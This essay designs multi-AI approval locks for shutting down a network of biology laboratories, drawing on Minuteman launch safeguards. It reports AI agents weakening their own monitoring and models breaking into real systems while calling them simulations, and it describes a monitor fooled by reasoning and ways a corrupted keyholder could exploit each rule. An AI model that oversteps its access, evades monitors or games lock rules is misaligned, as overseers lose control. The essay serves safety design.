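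AI systems already write much of the software at leading companies, so they may end up maintaining the locks that restrain them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported in October that agents at OpenAI had weakened the company's safety monitoring while working. A system that holds a key should therefore not be able to change the lock, and neither should other copies of the same model, which are likely to make the same mistakes.

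## Agreement among AI systems on urgent protective action

Suppose three AI systems from different developers, A, B and C, monitor a network of ten automated biology laboratories. One night, hospitals near one laboratory report an unusual pneumonia. An air filter at that laboratory has failed, and the laboratory's records show that it ordered DNA resembling the virus in the patients' samples. If the three systems agree, they can shut down the whole network by sealing the buildings, stopping the robots and holding every shipment. A reliable lock prevents any system from doing this alone.

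If the laboratory has released an engineered pathogen, millions of people could die unless somebody acts. But a needless shutdown would also do harm, because the network makes vaccines and tests samples for hospitals.

### How the case differs from a launch

Doing nothing is nearly always right for a launch crew. No president has ordered a nuclear strike since Nagasaki, so every Minuteman crew that left its keys alone did the right thing. In their 1961 report for the US Air Force, the Fletcher committee's engineers briefly mentioned the opposite danger of an "oversafe" system. They noted that having no missiles would rule out an unwanted launch but would leave the country in its least safe military position. They then considered only how to prevent launches. Whoever designs the laboratory lock has to address both dangers, because a refusal there may lead to deaths.

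The keyholders also have a harder question to answer than a launch crew, which checks whether a code matches a sealed copy. A, B and C have to judge whether the laboratory released the virus, and honest systems could read the same records and disagree. They could also get every detail right and still reach the wrong conclusion. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (2026) describes a case in which five connected objects each observed a real pattern but together mistook a correlation for a cause. Similarly, the laboratory's filter may have failed and its DNA order may be genuine, but the laboratory may have ordered the DNA to study an outbreak that had already begun.

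A third difference is that the AI systems could take temporary or limited action, which makes the laboratory case easier. They could hold shipments for an hour, or seal one building and leave the other sites open, whereas nobody can call back a Minuteman missile after launch.

Speed matters in both cases, but fast equipment doesn't require a fast decision. The Fletcher committee observed that leaders could take their time deciding on a quick launch, which need not be a reaction to a warning or even to an attack. Similarly, if a truck leaves the laboratory in half an hour and the gates take two minutes to close, the three systems have 28 minutes to decide, and faster gates would give them more.

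### The price of unanimity

The simplest rule is that all three must approve, so any single veto rejects a proposal. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) uses this rule as its baseline for how few proposals a group might accept.

Suppose each system wrongly refuses 5 percent of needed shutdowns, and their errors are independent. If two systems must both approve, they approve a needed shutdown with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so they block it 9.75 percent of the time. Three systems block it about 14.3 percent of the time. Adding keyholders therefore reduces the chance of a needless shutdown but increases the chance of a missed emergency.

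The alternative is a quorum, which lets some agents fail or dissent without blocking the decision (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The table compares several rules, assuming that each system also wrongly approves 1 percent of needless shutdowns. The last two columns assume that a tenth of each kind of error comes from a cause that affects every system at once.

| Who must approve | Needed shutdown blocked | Needless shutdown approved | Blocked, with shared errors | Approved, with shared errors |
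|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% | 9.3% | 0.108% |
| All of three | 14.3% | 0.0001% | 13.3% | 0.100% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.124% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 3% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

If the systems' errors are independent, requiring all three to agree instead of any two reduces needless shutdowns by a factor of about 300. If they share errors, it reduces them by only about a fifth, because most of the remaining mistakes are made by every system. It still blocks twelve times as many needed shutdowns.

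Whether that is worth it depends on what share of alarms are real. Using the figures with shared errors, if one alarm in 100 is real, unanimity does better than two out of three only if a needless shutdown does more than about five times as much harm as a missed release. If one alarm in 10,000 is real, that threshold falls to about a twentieth as much harm. A launch crew's situation is something like the second case, since real orders almost never come and a needless launch would be catastrophic. The laboratory case is probably closer to the first, and two out of three looks like the better rule for most of what the systems might do.

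These figures leave out deadlock, in which the systems do not agree in time to act. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tests agents with a game in which they must all settle on the same whole number and vote to stop before a deadline. They lose if they stop with different numbers or run out of time. A test of AI keyholders should also count a late decision as a failure.

### One guardian or several

Some writers would avoid the need for agreement by giving a single superintelligent system worldwide authority to find and remove catastrophic threats. They doubt that human institutions could foresee every threat, and they think one failure might be final. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that only an extremely powerful act could stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

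A single guardian's main advantage is speed. It could close the laboratories in seconds, and it could never deadlock. But by the figures above, it would still fail to act in 5 percent of real emergencies, more often than a system requiring two of three guardians to agree would. It would also shut the network needlessly in one false alarm out of 100, with no other system able to stop it. And a developer known to be preparing such a guardian would alarm its rivals, who might rush to finish their own.

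In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposed several guardians instead of one. Independent nonprofit laboratories in a group of democracies would each develop defensive AI, so that if one lost control of its system, the others could oppose it with systems at least as capable. Bengio accepts that dictators may act faster than democracies, but thinks they are prone to unwarranted confidence in one interpretation of events. A lone guardian that decided the DNA order proved a release could be making the same mistake. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio 2025) also lists concentrated power among the new catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Under the 2023 plan, the laboratories would share their progress, which would speed up their work but could also give their systems the same blind spots.

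In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the writer Ramez Naam prefers a world with many AI systems because he thinks the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, whereas more than a century of history shows what concentrated power can do. A reader replied that diversity isn't automatically good, giving the example of a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The reply is partly fair, because Naam's argument is about who should have power in general, and a single careless or hostile owner of a pathogen could cause a catastrophe.

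Bengio and Naam want several systems to act as counterweights to one another, which is different from requiring several systems to consent. If A, B and C could each close the laboratories alone, they would hardly ever miss a real release, but they would cause nearly three times as many needless shutdowns as one system would. *Preventing the Apocalypse with Power Distribution Theory* warns that if AI systems can shut down other AI systems, false alarms could escalate, and a system might strike first and call it defense. A shared lock prevents this but causes the wrongful refusals shown in the table.

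The same discussion raises the question of who decides when the systems disagree. If people do, the most capable system may win by framing the evidence well or overwhelming them with detail. Collusion would defeat an arrangement with several systems more completely, and If Anyone Builds It's *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* considers it likely among AI systems smart enough to matter. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests more optimistically that checks and balances might protect human interests even if no single system were safe on its own. For the laboratories, several systems with a shared lock seem better than one guardian unless the extra minutes would usually be fatal or the systems are likely to conspire.

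### Four Minuteman rules in the laboratory

Minuteman's designers and reviewers worked out four rules for cases where a keyholder might be mistaken, disloyal or dead. All four could help A, B and C, but each would also give an attacker a new method of attack.

#### Approvals that expire

Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, must all approve a shutdown. A approves one because of a faulty sensor, and B and C refuse. If A's approval still counted at the next alarm, only two more would be needed, just as one stored vote left a Minuteman squadron closer to launch. If approvals expired after ten minutes, A would have to look at the evidence again, and all three would be more likely to judge the same facts.

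But an attacker who wanted to protect the laboratory could try to keep the approvals from overlapping. Delaying C's data by eleven minutes would be enough, and might look like an ordinary network fault. The systems could get around such delays by renewing their approvals, but they would have to reexamine the evidence each time, because automatic renewal would bring back the stored vote.

#### A refusal that delays but cannot block forever

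In a Minuteman squadron, two launch centers could launch over a third's objection. The laboratory lock could similarly let A and B carry out a shutdown over C's refusal, after a 20-minute delay and only if both still approved. One faulty or corrupted system could then no longer block a shutdown indefinitely. If the systems' errors were independent, the share of needed shutdowns that never happen would fall from 14.3 percent to 0.7 percent, although most of the additional shutdowns would come 20 minutes late.

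A corrupted C could exploit the 20-minute delay. If the systems voted on each of the ten laboratories separately, C might get ten delays, so the rule should allow only one for the whole incident. Even one might give the truck enough time to leave. John Bower, the RAND analyst, considered this kind of misuse in 1961. One option he described was a reset command that would cancel a launch command only after a few minutes, so that nobody could use it to hold up a squadron. For the laboratories, A and B could likewise stop the truck at once, and C's objection could release it only later.

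The delay also does not prevent the shutdown when two systems are both wrong, unless they use the time to consider C's reasons.

#### A sole surviving keyholder

If the last working system could never act alone, an attacker could protect the laboratory by disabling any two of the three. A rule could let the remaining system act after a long wait, as in the original Minuteman force, or as soon as a roll call showed that the other two had stopped responding, as Bower proposed.

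This rule is the most dangerous of the four to copy. If C wanted to close the laboratories and the others refused, it could block them and then claim to be the only survivor. From C's end of the connection, a system would look the same whether it had been destroyed, disconnected or blocked by C itself. A missile crew would have had to cut many cables to isolate itself, but an AI system with access to the right firewall might need to change only one setting.

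The hosts of the missing systems could confirm over a separate channel that their systems had failed. Under the current Air Force rule for peacetime, a sole center can stop a launch but not start one. A similar limit could also apply here, so that a lone surviving system could hold shipments and call for help, but a person would have to replace a missing keyholder before anyone closed the network.

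#### A separate human enable step

Under the fourth rule, the systems' agreement would have no effect until a person, such as a duty officer at a health agency, enabled the lock. This could catch an error that all three systems shared if the officer had information they lacked. The officer could telephone the laboratory and ask why it had ordered the DNA. An officer who had only a summary written by A, B and C would add much less protection. The Fletcher committee accepted a similar weakness when it put the enable switches in the same room as the launch keys.

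Requiring an officer's approval would give attackers a person to deceive, threaten or keep away from the telephone. The lock's default when nobody answers also matters. Minuteman missiles were meant to enable themselves if the signal keeping them disabled stopped. If a laboratory lock worked this way, an attacker who had already fooled the AI systems could cause a shutdown by cutting the officer's line. Cutting the line would instead prevent a shutdown if the lock stayed closed until the officer answered.

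### Less agreement for smaller steps

The level of agreement required can vary with the action. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* suggests setting the number of approvals according to the stakes and whether the action can be reversed. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) applies a similar rule to automated changes to computer systems. A request fails if an evaluator with veto power rejects it, or if enough others do. It passes if it gets enough approvals and too few rejections to block it, and otherwise it is escalated. Riskier changes need more approvals, more varied evaluators or a human review.

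For the laboratories, the steps might look like this.

| Step | What it takes to undo | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Hold shipments from the suspected laboratory for an hour | Nothing, since the hold ends by itself | Any one system |
| Seal that laboratory for six hours | Staff reopen it, with some experiments lost | Any two systems, and a duty officer can cancel |
| Shut down all ten laboratories | Perhaps weeks of work, with vaccine running short | Any two systems and a duty officer |
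| Burn the stored samples | Nobody can undo it | All three systems and two officials |

Under this arrangement, people can usually keep a key to the drastic steps without delaying the urgent ones. The first step has to happen within minutes, but one system can take it alone, and little is lost if that system is wrong. The hour it gains is enough to wake an officer, call the laboratory and test another patient's sample. If an emergency leaves no time for these checks, somebody has to decide beforehand what the systems may do without a person, as American presidents did when they gave commanders advance authority. The systems' authority could cover sealing the suspected building, but I would not extend it to burning the samples.

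Grading has its own problems. A single system could close the laboratory by renewing a one-hour hold all week, so the lock has to count repeated small steps as a large one. Holding a truck can do irreversible harm if a patient needs the medicine on it, even though the hold looks reversible. Even a brief hold could alert a guilty operator, who might then destroy the evidence or release what is left.

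Splitting up the work could provide another check. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes a company whose AI agents decide which lake each factory pollutes. A lake is harmed only if several factories pollute it. The designers assign the factories so that, after the first choices, two different agents can each still prevent the harm by sending their own factory's waste elsewhere. One rogue agent therefore can't cause the harm alone. To protect against *k* rogue agents working together, *k* + 1 agents must each be able to prevent it. A, B and C could similarly each control part of a shutdown, so that a system that reconsidered could withhold its part. However, this guards only against harmful action. In a real release, each additional system able to stop the shutdown could also stop it wrongly.

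### Keyholders that misjudge what is real

All these rules depend on the systems correctly judging whether they are dealing with a real laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models seriously misjudged whether their targets were real. In cybersecurity tests, the models had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them, and they broke into real systems.

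Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. It clearly recognized evidence of the real internet in only about 1 percent of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. The model could recognize the evidence, but its earlier reasoning and commitment to the task seem to have distorted its judgment.

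In the laboratory case, a system that mistook a real alarm for a drill might ignore the outbreak, or might approve a shutdown carelessly because it expected no one to get hurt. The Fletcher committee's engineers noticed that major weapons accidents happened most often during tests and exercises, when people had removed one or more safeguards. Anthropic also ran its tests without the cybersecurity safeguards on its released models.

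Another keyholder might not have caught the mistake. Anthropic had one of its AI monitors review the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions when it could not see Mythos 5's reasoning, but only about 1 percent when it could, because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A, B and C should therefore judge the raw evidence before they read one another's arguments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that agents give their first answers blind and in varying order. It also suggests keeping the shared history short and adding a dissenting agent. As a further check, each keyholder could have a fresh copy of itself, with no history of the case, review the evidence before the keyholder votes.

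A fresh copy is no guarantee, though. In another incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name was almost identical to the fictional target's. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic replayed part of the record, the model acted against the company's system about 69 percent of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, mostly harmless reading, and a firm instruction from the operator stopped the behavior entirely. A keyholder therefore needs to establish separately that the laboratory is real and that the keyholder has permission to close it.

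The timing of that check also matters. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The laboratory lock should prompt for confirmation just before the doors close, since a warning given at the start of the night may have lost its effect by then.

Keyholders also need a way to say that they can't tell. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its test after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times and eventually broke into an outside system. Anthropic then gave a different model a working way to stop, in a replay that began where the target had shut down, and that model stopped within four turns every time. A lock that accepts only yes or no could lead an uncertain system to guess. If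 the system could abstain instead, a person could make the decision while a short hold was in force.

These incidents involved single models attacking computers, so they are indirect evidence about systems that vote on a shutdown. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 percent and 33 percent. But the newer models took these actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Drills for A, B and C would have the same flaw, because a system that recognizes a drill may vote differently when the laboratory is real.
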